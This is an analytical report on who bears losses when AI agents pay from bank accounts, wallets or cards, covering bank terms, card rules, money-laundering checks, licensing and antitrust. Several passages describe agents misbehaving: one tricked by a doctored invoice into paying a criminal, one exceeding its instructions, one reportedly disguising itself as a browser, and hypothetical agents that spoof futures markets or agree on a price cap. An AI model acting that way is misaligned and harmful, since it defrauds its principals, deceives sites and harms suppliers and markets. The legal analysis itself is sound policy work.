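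CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing Axios, reported on 23 October that major banks were detecting unauthorised activity by outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In many cases the customers had given the agent their username and password, which broke the bank's terms. An agent with a valid password can look much like the customer, so a bank can forbid such agents more easily than it can stop them. The banks then said who pays when a customer gives an agent access anyway.

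On 27 October, JPMorgan changed its terms to bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. A customer who allows it accepts all risks and losses, even if the agent does something unintended (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*). On the same day, Bank of America warned customers not to give AI agents their login details. In mid-November, Citi made customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or a criminal hacks it. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November, three days before Black Friday.

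### What Wells Fargo's customers agreed to

In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo told customers that it "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It also said that anyone who kept using its online services after 24 November accepted the new agreement.

*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new section 15 of the bank's agreement, which treats an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification." The agreement defines AI agents broadly enough to include software that takes "non-autonomous" action for someone, which could cover a bookkeeping script that runs every Friday.

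Suppose the café banks with Wells Fargo and gives its AI agent the online banking login. The agent reads a doctored invoice and sends $300 to a criminal. Under the clause on deemed authorisation, the bank treats the owner as having sent the money, whatever the owner told the agent to do. The owner also bears the loss if the agent goes beyond its instructions, for example by paying a supplier the owner told it to avoid.

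Wells Fargo also disclaims any duty to verify whether an agent has authority for a payment, or to monitor or review what agents do, and it does none of these things. According to Faisal, this applies even when someone has manipulated the information the agent acts on, so the café could not complain that the bank should have noticed the doctored invoice.

The most unusual clause requires customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. If the café owner disconnects the agent in the provider's app on Monday, the agent pays $300 on Wednesday and the owner calls the bank on Thursday, the café bears the loss, even if the owner has a screenshot from Monday.

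Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to tie a customer's liability to proof of this kind, according to American Banker, which Colliander cites. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. That is a fair reason to require notice but a weaker one to require proof as well, because once a customer has called, the bank knows that the agent should no longer have access. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it kept going anyway.

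A customer who has shared a login should probably change the password as well as call the bank, because the bank's systems will record the change.

### How different is this from lending the login to a person?

Much of section 15 extends terms that Wells Fargo already applied to people acting for a customer. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for all actions by a delegate, such as an employee with access to the account, "including those you did not want or intend." That responsibility ends once the customer has told the bank to remove the delegate and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

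Customers have more control over a human delegate, though. Wells Fargo's tools can let a bookkeeper view an account without being able to move money, and each delegate must have their own username and password, so the bank can enforce the limit and see who did what. Neither control works on an AI agent that uses the owner's login. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to make customers register their agents, which could eventually let it offer similar controls.

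The May version also sends most disputes to binding arbitration and prevents customers from joining class actions. The bank's summary of the November changes lists no change to these terms, so a customer who lost $300 would probably have to go to a private arbitrator, whose decision would not bind anyone else. This may delay a clear court ruling on who is responsible for AI agents' payments.

Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply their terms only as far as the law allows, so consumers keep their statutory refund rights. The café has much less protection because it is a business.

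The terms also seem to leave many ordinary purchases unaffected. Section 15 covers agents that use the bank's online, mobile and business banking services. An agent that pays with a restricted card token never logs in to the bank, so disputes about its purchases would probably still follow the card rules. The terms may lead people to use tokens instead of sharing passwords, which would be an improvement.

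### Who could have known about the mistake?

The banks' best argument against bearing the losses is that they can't see what the customer asked for. When a café's agent sends $300, the bank sees an account number, an amount and a correct password, but not the owner's instruction to pay only known suppliers. The bank also didn't choose the agent and has no contract with the agent's provider.

Customers can reply that they do not know much more, because they can read their own instructions but cannot inspect the AI model or predict how it will respond to hidden text on an invoice. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University whom Colliander quotes from Wired, points out that consumers approve goals rather than every click. Banks also already check customers' devices and typing rhythm for signs of fraud, so they may be able to recognise an agent and hold an unusual payment without knowing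 what the customer asked for.

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear the losses directly. In The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), he criticises technology companies for treating people's money like a new toy and says they cannot break things and fix them later when real money is involved. Banks would benefit from this arrangement, but it has some justification, because the AI provider holds both the customer's request and the record of what the agent did, and can change the software.

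Providers can argue that some losses come from vague instructions, and that having to pay for every disappointing purchase would attract dishonest claims. But they may currently pay very little. In 2025, OpenAI's general terms of use capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month throughout those 12 months could recover at most $240, unless consumer law overrode the cap.

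In a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, the largest share of respondents, 39%, thought the AI company should be liable when an agent goes wrong, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Another 20% chose the customer, 15% wanted liability shared depending on the circumstances, and 14% chose the merchant.

### The banks' other reason for caution

Banks could also lose money if AI agents work well. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, while an agent could move spare cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to Albu's account of a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year, but would earn $400 at 4%.

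JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The cost would be lower if only some of the money moved, and many customers need to keep a balance for their bills. Still, even a fraction of that would give the banks a strong reason to keep outside agents from transferring customers' money.

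Banks are also developing AI assistants, and Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by Colliander. The exemption looks self-serving, although a bank can test and control its own software in ways that it cannot with someone else's.

The banks also have real security concerns. Bank of America says it is working with agent providers to prevent cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved. If safety is the main reason for the blocks, the banks should let agents in once providers can identify their agents, limit what they do and pay for their errors.

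Banks anticipated the issue. In autumn 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, held a symposium on consumer protection and agentic payment tools, which it describes in *Agentic AI Payments*.

### California's examination of the terms

US regulators privately welcomed the restrictions in October, according to Albu, although officials thought the law might need clarifying. They have been less comfortable with the terms on losses. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) covered reports that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

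A person can welcome the blocks and still question the terms, which determine who bears the losses that the blocks fail to prevent.

Under federal consumer finance law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The same considerations are likely to matter in California. Banks would argue that customers can avoid the harm completely by not giving their password to an AI agent. That argument seems good against a customer who ignored a clear warning, but less convincing against one who disconnected the agent, reasonably believed it had stopped and did not know they also needed to tell the bank.

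The clause on proof therefore seems more vulnerable than the basic rule that customers are responsible for an agent they have given access. A bank could make the clause fairer at little cost by adding a button to its app that ends every agent's access and records the time.

### What the card networks cover

Visa and Mastercard both let cardholders dispute payments they did not authorise, processing errors, and goods that never arrived or do not match the seller's description. These grounds are little help to a shopper who wanted blue trousers but whose agent bought underwear, because the underwear matched the seller's listing.

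The merchant usually has to repay a fraudulent online purchase, but the card issuer normally bears the loss if it confirmed the shopper's identity through an extra step, such as an approval in the bank's app. The card networks will have to decide whether an approval in an AI agent's wallet counts as such a check. If it does, merchants will have a good reason to accept orders from agents that use these wallets. Otherwise, they may prefer to turn the agents away.

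American Express has committed to cover certain errors by AI agents. This is easier for American Express than for Visa or Mastercard because it issues most of its own cards as well as running the network, so it can pay the cardholder itself and build the cost into its fees. Visa and Mastercard do not issue cards, so to make a similar promise they would have to commit thousands of banks to pay or fund it themselves.

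With ChatGPT Wallet, any refund comes through the card issuer and not from OpenAI, so two people who make the same purchase through the same agent could get different results if they use different cards.

| What went wrong | Bank login, under Wells Fargo's terms | Visa or Mastercard | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the AI agent and pays | The customer, except where the law caps the loss | The merchant or card issuer | The merchant or American Express |
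| The seller never delivers | The customer, who has to pursue the seller | The merchant | The merchant |
| The AI agent buys the wrong item | The customer | Usually the customer | American Express, for the errors it covers |

### Refusing AI agents entry

A shop can avoid these disputes by refusing orders from AI agents. Amazon has blocked purchases through Muse, and United Airlines has said it will limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily. Amazon's block matters because Muse placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November.

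Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept accessing its site after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the user and should be able to do what the user can do.

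The dispute is over whether an agent can enter a customer's Amazon account with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization." In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to succeed and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected accounts. The appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. Neither decision was a final ruling on the law.

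An earlier case favours Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company that had people's permission to use their Facebook accounts broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a customer's consent is not enough once the website's owner has clearly refused. But in a 2022 case about LinkedIn profiles, the court thought that collecting data anyone can view without logging in probably did not break the same law. An AI agent may therefore be free to read a shop's listings but have no right to order from a customer's account.

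If this approach holds, it could matter even more for banks than for shops. A bank that has told a provider to keep its agent out of customers' accounts might be able to sue the provider directly, rather than relying only on terms that make the customer pay.

Shops have good reasons to keep some agents out. A badly designed agent can place duplicate orders, and one that disguises itself as a person makes it much harder to reconstruct what happened. But Amazon also sells advertising on its pages, which an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore. Amazon's position on agents is not entirely consistent, since in 2025 it launched Buy for Me, a feature that orders products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

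### When should a shop have to let an AI agent in?

A shop that decides for itself whether to accept agents will turn away some that do more good than harm, because it does not count all of the benefit to its customers. Suppose an agent saves a shopper $5 worth of time on each order, but the shop loses $3 in advertising income and spends $1 on security checks. The net benefit is $1 an order, but the shop is $4 worse off, so it turns the agent away.

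Certification can change whether a shop should admit an agent. If the agent comes from an unknown provider and the shop has to spend $3 on security, the total cost is $6, and refusing the agent is better for everyone combined. A certificate that cut the security cost back to $1 would make the agent worth admitting, as long as the certificate cost less than $1 an order. This supports a duty to admit certified agents, but not all agents.

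The provider could also pay the shop to admit its agent. If the provider passed the fee on to the shopper, any fee between $4 and $5 would leave both the shop and the shopper better off without a law. Such deals may fail when the shop has its own agent and wants to keep customers away from a competing one, or when a large shop doesn't bother to negotiate with a small provider. A legal duty to admit agents would be most useful in those cases, and it could let the shop charge a fee to cover its security costs.

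Whether the fee should also cover lost advertising is harder to decide. Shoppers would then be paying to avoid adverts that may have steered them to worse products, but if the fee leaves advertising out, the shop may raise its prices to make up the $3. Small shops that sell little advertising would probably gain from admitting agents either way.

A rule requiring shops to accept orders from AI agents would also need to cover who bears the losses. It would be unfair to make a shop accept an agent's orders and then pay for the agent's mistakes.

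### Who can prevent the errors most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place a loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

Suppose errors cost an average of $1 an order, and any one of the provider, the bank or the customer could cut that to $0.50. The provider could do it for $0.10 an order by checking each order against the customer's request. The bank could do it for $0.80 an order by calling customers about unusual payments. Customers could do it by checking everything closely, but this would take $2 worth of their attention.

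| Who bears the losses | Cost of their repair | What the repair saves them | Do they make it? | Total cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $0.10 | $0.50 | Yes | $0.60 |
| Bank | $0.80 | $0.50 | No | $1.00 |
| Customer | $2.00 | $0.50 | No | $1.00 |

The agent's errors get fixed only if its provider is liable for the losses. A bank that bears the losses would rather pay $1 in refunds than spend $0.80 to cut those refunds by $0.50, and customers would rather accept the occasional error than spend $2 worth of attention. Making the provider bear the losses would save $400,000 on a million orders.

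The provider would probably pass its costs on, so the customer might pay $0.60 more per order. That is still better than bearing $1 in errors. People would also use the agent for purchases in which its help is worth, say, $0.80, which they would make by hand if they had to bear the errors themselves.

The result changes if the parties can bargain easily, as the economist Ronald Coase showed for disputes of this kind. A liable bank could offer the provider $0.30 an order to add the check. The bank would then pay $0.80 an order, including $0.50 for the remaining errors, instead of $1, and the provider would make a profit of $0.20. A liable customer could do the same by offering anything between $0.10 and $0.50. When bargaining is easy, the provider adds the check whoever is liable, and liability only determines who pays for it.

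Shoppers can't realistically negotiate with a provider over $0.40 an order, because reading the contract would take more time than that is worth. Competition might partly make up for this, since a provider could advertise a safer agent and charge $0.10 more for it. But shoppers would need to know which agents make fewer errors, and the people in Anthropic's Project Deal did not notice when a weaker model got them worse prices.

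Banks are in a better position to bargain because each one represents millions of customers. A bank could use the blocks more constructively by admitting only those agents whose providers agree to pay for certain errors. But if one bank pays a provider to improve its agent, every other bank benefits too, so each may wait for another to pay. Banks also have little to gain from paying for improvements if their customers already bear the losses, so the 2026 terms, which shift losses to customers, weaken banks' reason to bargain for safer agents.

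The repair costs the provider $0.10 and prevents $0.50 in losses, so it saves the provider money if the provider bears more than 20% of those losses. A cap that left the provider with only 10% would be too low, because the repair would save it $0.05 and cost $0.10.

Leaving customers with part of the loss can also be useful, because full refunds for every error would remove their reason to make clear requests. Suppose the provider has made its repair, and customers could prevent another $0.10 of errors by adding a detail such as "trousers, not underwear", which takes attention worth $0.02. If customers bear a quarter of the losses, adding the detail saves them $0.025, so they have a reason to do it. The provider bears the other three-quarters and still saves $0.375 by making its repair.

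The numbers in this example are invented, and the party that can prevent an error most cheaply will differ from one error to another. The provider is probably best placed to catch an order for 500 boxes when the owner asked for 50. A bank can compare the name on an account with the name on the invoice more cheaply than the provider can, and only the café owner can tell the agent about a customer's nut allergy. A rule that puts all of these losses on one party, as Wells Fargo's terms largely do, will fail to prevent some errors that another party could have stopped cheaply. Making providers liable would also achieve little if they could not pay, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

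## How can money-laundering and licensing rules apply when the payer is software?

Banks have to know whose money they move, regardless of who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes. Anti-money-laundering rules don't require a human to send each payment, but they rely on a regulated firm that knows which person or company is behind it. Some AI agents can now make payments without such a firm.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global anti-money-laundering standards through recommendations that countries turn into national law. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that anti-money-laundering duties generally fall on intermediaries, such as banks and crypto exchanges, rather than on the individuals who pay.

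### Five checks and three ways to pay

A regulated firm normally has to do five things:

- Check who the customer is, for example from a passport or a company's registration.
- Find the human beings who ultimately own or control a customer that is a company.
- Screen customers and recipients against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that others may not pay.
- Send details of the payer and recipient along with a transfer. For digital currency, this is known as the Travel Rule.
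- Report suspicious activity to the authorities.

If the café's AI agent pays from the café's bank account, the first four checks work much as before. The bank identified the café and its owner when it opened the account, and it still knows where each payment is going. Spotting suspicious activity is harder, because the bank sees the payments but not the instructions that led to them.

A provider might instead collect money from thousands of customers in one pooled account and pay suppliers from there. The provider's bank then knows the provider but may not know about the café. FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026) describes how criminals can exploit similar arrangements, with some offshore crypto firms posing as retail users to open accounts at licensed firms and then running other people's payments through those accounts. In a more legitimate case, Germany licensed a company whose business clients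 would pass its digital euros on to their own customers. The company could not see those customers, so Germany required it to check the business clients more closely.

In the third arrangement, the AI agent pays from a digital-currency wallet and its software has the key.

| Check | Customer's bank account | Provider's pooled account | Wallet whose key the AI agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The bank checks | The provider checks, if it is regulated | Nobody has to check |
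| Owners of a company | The bank checks | The provider checks, if it is regulated | Nobody has to check |
| Sanctions | The bank screens both sides | The bank may see only the provider and the recipient | The principal must comply, but no firm screens the payment |
| Payer and recipient details | The bank sends them | They may name the provider instead of the customer | The blockchain shows two addresses |
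| Suspicious activity | The bank reports it | The provider sees the most, but reports only if it is regulated | Nobody has to report it |

### Paying 300 suppliers in an hour

Suppose a market-research company has an AI agent buy data on café prices from 300 small suppliers. The agent pays each of them $2 in stablecoins through x402. It spends $600 in an hour, making a payment every 12 seconds. The company bought the stablecoins from a licensed exchange and moved them to its own wallet. The agent runs on the company's computer and uses the wallet's key. The suppliers have their own wallets.

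No firm clearly has a duty to know both the payer and the recipient of any of these payments. The exchange knows the company but sees only a $600 transfer to a wallet. Singapore expects exchanges to take extra care with such transfers, for example by verifying that the customer owns the wallet and understanding the transfer's purpose. The company would pass these checks before any of the 300 payments took place.

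The stablecoin's issuer can see every transfer on the public blockchain and can often freeze coins. But it usually knows only the customers who buy coins from it directly, mostly exchanges and institutions. In April 2026, the US Treasury's money-laundering and sanctions offices, FinCEN and OFAC, proposed rules for issuers. The required customer checks would generally cover only these direct customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that issuers would also need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions. An issuer could therefore stop a payment to a blacklisted wallet without knowing who any of the 300 suppliers are.

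Many x402 payments also pass through a facilitator, a service that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. A facilitator might count as a regulated firm if it transfers money for others as a business, but it could argue that it only passes on a message the payer has already signed. A supplier who converts the $2 to ordinary money will probably use an exchange that must identify the supplier, but the exchange may see only an unfamiliar address for the payer.

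No firm has a duty to report direct payments between private wallets, which FATF calls "a structural gap." In its 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated these payments as high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected and assessed data on them.

The company could close much of the gap by leaving its stablecoins at the exchange and having the agent send instructions there. The exchange would then know the payer and could screen each recipient. Whether it had to send details with every $2 payment would depend on the country. The EU applies the Travel Rule to digital-currency transfers of any size, but the US threshold is $3,000. By 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered FATF's question had passed a Travel Rule law, but 55 of those had not yet taken supervisory action under it.

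Unlike the rules that focus on intermediaries, sanctions also bind the payer. US authorities can impose civil penalties even on someone who did not know the recipient was under sanctions. If one of the 300 suppliers is under sanctions, the research company may have broken the law by paying it $2, even though no person there chose that supplier. An innocent instruction can also create regulatory risk. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) cites a law firm's example of an agent that, trying to cut transaction costs, routes a payment through an intermediary that creates such a risk.

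The company could have ordinary software screen every address before the agent pays. Gong suggests that agents could buy this screening from other agents and warns that a missed match can have legal consequences. Screening addresses is weaker than screening names because a sanctioned supplier can create a new address in seconds.

### Why monitoring may flag the wrong payers

An honest AI agent's rapid payments can look like money laundering as well as fraud. FATF's warning signs include a large sum sent to many unconnected recipients in a short time. The $600 for café data is probably too small to match, but an agent that paid 300 suppliers $200 each in an hour would send $60,000, which could.

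AI agents could overwhelm a bank's investigators with false alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has a million customers, of whom 100 launder money, and it flags anyone who pays more than 100 new recipients in an hour. The rule flags 80 launderers and 400 innocent customers, so one alert in six is correct. Then another 20,000 honest customers start using AI agents that pay this way. The bank now has 20,480 alerts, and only one in 256 is correct. If its staff can still investigate only 480 and pick them at random, they will find about two launderers instead of 80. The same problem arises whenever many honest customers adopt a once-rare habit that the bank treats as suspicious.

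Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but let more launderers through. Launderers can also use an AI agent to spread payments over several weeks and vary the amounts until the payments look like a person's.

Freshfields suggests giving fraud systems more context, such as the customer's original instruction and the agent's history. This should clear many honest customers, but it is less useful for catching launderers, who can write a plausible instruction. Suppose one criminal secretly owns all 300 data suppliers, and each sells a worthless file for $200. The records would show a genuine request, 300 deliveries and 300 matching payments.

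Investigators might do better to follow the money after the purchase. If all 300 suppliers soon send their earnings to the same account, that is hard to explain if they are independent businesses. The exchange that holds the account would be best placed to notice.

### When does a provider need a licence?

Whether a provider has to carry out these checks depends largely on whether its business is regulated. In the UK and EU, a company normally needs authorisation to run a payment initiation service, which orders a payment at a customer's request from an account the customer holds with another firm. An AI agent service that tells the café's bank to pay a roaster seems to fit this definition, even if the provider never handles the money. The provider could have a licensed company send the order instead. A provider that only sells software for the café to run on its own computer could argue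 that the café sends the order itself.

In the UK and EU, a provider that holds customers' money in a pooled account and pays shops from it will probably need a licence to provide payment services or issue electronic money. An exception covers commercial agents, which are legal agents that negotiate or conclude purchases for only the buyer or only the seller. The company behind a shopping agent might try to use this exception, although taking commission from shops could weaken its case. But if it qualified as its customers' legal agent, it would owe them duties that they could rely on when a purchase went wrong.

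In the United States, a business that accepts money from one person and sends it to another is generally a money transmitter. It must register with FinCEN and usually needs state licences. Many states exempt companies that collect payments for the seller, but this does not help a provider whose AI agent acts for the buyer. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* lists the state rules as an unsettled question for payments by AI agents.

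| What the provider does | UK and EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends products and leaves payment to the customer | Normally no payment licence | Normally no payment licence |
| Passes a card token to the merchant, and the card companies move the money | Probably no payment licence, depending on the provider's role | Probably not a money transmitter |
| Tells the customer's bank to pay | Probably a payment initiation service | Probably not a money transmitter if it never receives the money |
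| Pays shops from a pooled account | Probably needs a licence, unless an exception applies | Probably a money transmitter |
| Controls the key to a customer's stablecoin wallet | Probably a regulated crypto business | Probably a money transmitter |
| Supplies wallet software, and only the customer controls the key | Normally no licence | Normally not a money transmitter |

For wallets, the important question is who can use the key. A key that an AI agent "holds" is stored on a computer that belongs to someone. FATF defines an unhosted wallet as one whose user has exclusive control over the key. If the provider stores the key on its own servers and could use it, the customer doesn't have exclusive control, and the provider looks much more like a regulated firm. Keeping the key on the customer's device, or in hardware that the provider cannot read, would help the provider stay outside the rules.

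That may not be enough if the provider can still change what the agent does with the key. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) addresses a similar problem in financial services that run as code on a blockchain. It says the standards do not cover the software but do cover a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service. Signs of this include profiting from the service and being able to change its settings. If applied to AI agents, the test would probably cover a company that pays on behalf of thousands of customers through an agent it can reprogram. A firm whose agent spends only the firm's own money would not be running a payment business.

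The test has been hard to use. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey questions on these services, only two had licensed or registered one.

### Chopra: "There is no AI exception"

On 16 November 2026, Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, told an event in New York that licensing requirements in fields such as banking and medicine still apply when businesses use AI. "There is no AI exception," he said, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). His agency, whose departments enforce state law on financial services, was considering court action against companies that break the rules. The report named no company or specific violation.

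Chopra's statement rules out the argument that a company needs no licence because software does the work. A provider that passes on a card token without receiving any money, for example, can still argue that its activity would not need a licence even if a person did it.

The threat of prosecution is weaker at the federal level. According to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*, the US Justice Department has said it will not bring criminal charges against a company for lacking a state licence or FinCEN registration unless the violation was wilful. A provider that made an honest mistake about unclear rules would probably avoid those charges, but a state could still sue it.

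Other authorities have said less about licences and more about the firms they already supervise. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials in different parts of the world, also on 16 November, raised the issues of how to keep institutions accountable for the agents they deploy and how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. The British FCA's plans for a framework address similar issues. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, asked in a 2026 consultation whether its proposed practices for governing AI would work for agents. FATF's July update discusses AI agents mainly as tools for criminals, who can use them to find weaknesses in financial software.

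### Can a bank "know your agent"?

Financial firms call their customer checks "know your customer". Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, has warned that "know your agent" will be these firms' next compliance challenge (Gordon, 2026, *'Know your agent'*). By November 2026, Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business Kinexys and the business-payment companies BILL and Billtrust were piloting know-your-agent checks (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

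Gong divides the idea into five checks: who operates the agent and takes responsibility for it, what it is able to do, what it is permitted to do, what led to a particular action, and who can stop it or put things right. Gong separates the second check from the third because an agent that is able to sign payments may not have permission to do so.

For money laundering, it helps to keep three tasks apart: identifying the software, identifying its principal and judging its conduct.

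Identifying the software is useful when a particular version has a fault, because banks can then pause every agent that runs it. But an honest company and a launderer can use copies of the same agent, so banks learn little about where the money came from by identifying the software. Banning an agent also achieves little if its owner can register a copy under another name. Gong cites research that found many entries in a blockchain registry for agents were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

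Identifying the principal is more useful than identifying the agent, because a person or company can be fined, refused an account or prosecuted. This takes ordinary customer checks, plus proof that the agent acts for that customer. These checks do not show that the customer is honest, since launderers often use real companies with clean records.

A bank needs a record of an agent's past actions to judge its conduct, and a new agent has none. Good reviews can be fake, and past behaviour is a poor guide once the provider changes the model or gives the agent new tools. The bank would therefore need to keep monitoring the agent after approving it.

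"Know your agent" checks seem most useful to a bank that already knows its customer and wants to tell that customer's agent from a thief's. They help much less with the 300 data purchases, because none of the suppliers has a duty to identify the buyer. A supplier that makes $2 on a sale also has little reason to turn away an anonymous buyer.

### The privacy objection

Requiring identification for every payment could reveal far more about the payer than cash does. If the research company had to give its name with each $2 purchase, 300 strangers would learn what it was investigating. If anyone published its wallet address with its name, competitors could read its past and future purchases on the public blockchain. For a person, the same record could reveal an illness or a political interest.

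The usual reply is that a payer can be identifiable without being publicly identified. A licensed firm could check the company once and issue a digital credential stating that the company had been checked and was not under sanctions. The agent would show the credential to each supplier without revealing the company's name, which the firm would disclose only when the law required it. Gong similarly argues that payment records need not be public as long as the right parties can obtain them. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Gong thinks they may eventually help but regards them as a specialised technique.

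This reply works well against the fear that suppliers will learn too much, but less well against the fear of surveillance, because the licensed firm would still have a file that a government could demand or a hacker could steal. The credential would also need frequent renewal as sanctions lists change. If the agent used a new pseudonym for each purchase to stop suppliers from combining their records, it would also hide the pattern that might expose a launderer. Exempting small payments would protect more privacy, as long as someone could still detect a large sum split into many small ones.

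Someone would also have to run the scheme. According to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), no institution is currently responsible for identifying who controls a crypto wallet. About 170 people from government, finance, technology and other fields attended the coalition's summit in Vilnius in October 2026.

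## Who answers when AI agents break market rules?

Identity checks can show whose money an AI agent spends, but some market rules also depend on what people intended or agreed to. Under US law, a trader usually commits market manipulation only if they meant to mislead others or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so. Competing firms break the ban on price-fixing only if they agree on a price. An AI agent can cause the same harm even if nobody at the firm intended it or agreed to anything.

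### Manipulation without a manipulator

In spoofing, a form of market manipulation, a trader places large buy orders that other traders take as a sign of demand, sells when the price rises, and then cancels the orders. US commodities law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." The main US ban on securities fraud also requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness, which means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have known about it.

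Prosecutors can meet this test when a person planned the scheme and software only carried it out. In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose programs placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy."

Suppose instead that a coffee importer tells an AI agent to sell coffee futures at the best price, and the agent starts spoofing without being asked, because that raises the price. A US prosecutor would have to show that someone at the importer knew what the agent was doing or ignored clear warnings, which would be much easier if the exchange had already complained.

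EU and UK regulators have an easier task because they don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead before fining a firm for orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about demand. Criminal cases still generally require intent.

### A maximum price that no human proposed

In an example from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), a purchasing agent looking for the lowest price agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers.

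Suppose three competing cafés buy most of a small roaster's beans, 1,000 pounds a month at $10 a pound. Each owner tells an AI agent to get beans as cheaply as possible. One agent messages the others to suggest that none of them pay more than $8, and the others agree. The roaster has few other customers, so it accepts the lower price and loses $2,000 a month. None of the owners suggested the $8 limit or saw the messages.

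The law generally treats buyers' cartels like sellers' cartels, even though a maximum price saves the buyers money. In 1948, the US Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners that had agreed on what they would pay beet growers. A US court can award victims three times their loss and hold each cartel member liable for the full amount, so each café could owe the roaster $6,000 for every month of the cap.

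The result depends on how the agents arrived at $8:

| What happened | Is there an agreement? |
|---|---|
| The agents exchange messages and accept $8 | Probably, if a court treats the messages as the cafés' own |
| One agent proposes $8 and the others refuse | No, although the US Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude |
| All three cafés use one provider, whose software sets a cap from their private bids | Possibly, especially if the cafés knew how it worked |
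| Each agent sees the others' past bids and stops bidding above $8 | Probably not |

In the last case, an agent that offers $8.20 gets more beans only until the others match it, so each may do better by staying at $8. Economists call this tacit collusion. US law does not forbid it unless there is an agreement, and EU law also lets firms adapt independently to what their competitors do.

### Which legal theories reach the cafés?

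If a human buyer had sent the messages, the café could be liable even if its owner had forbidden them. In 1972, a US appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for taking part in a boycott of suppliers. A purchasing agent at one of its hotels had threatened a supplier, contrary to his managers' instructions.

The Hilton employee had a state of mind that the court could attribute to the company. The US Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme," and in the café example no human made such a commitment. A court could treat the agent as a tool and its messages as the café's own, much as contract law does. It probably would if the messages plainly set a price, because otherwise firms could escape the ban by automating their negotiations. Sending an owner to prison would be much harder, since a prosecutor would have to show that the owner knowingly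 joined the scheme.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for what its pricing algorithm does, just as it would be for an employee or an outside consultant working under its direction or control.

If a separate company runs the agent and the café does not control it, an EU court might look to *VM Remonts*, a 2016 case about a contractor that helped several firms coordinate their bids. The Court of Justice held that a firm answers for an independent contractor's collusion if any of these is true:

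- The firm directed or controlled the contractor.
- It knew of the anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them.
- It could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

The third condition could matter most for AI agents. As researchers publish more experiments in which agents collude, firms find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen collusion.

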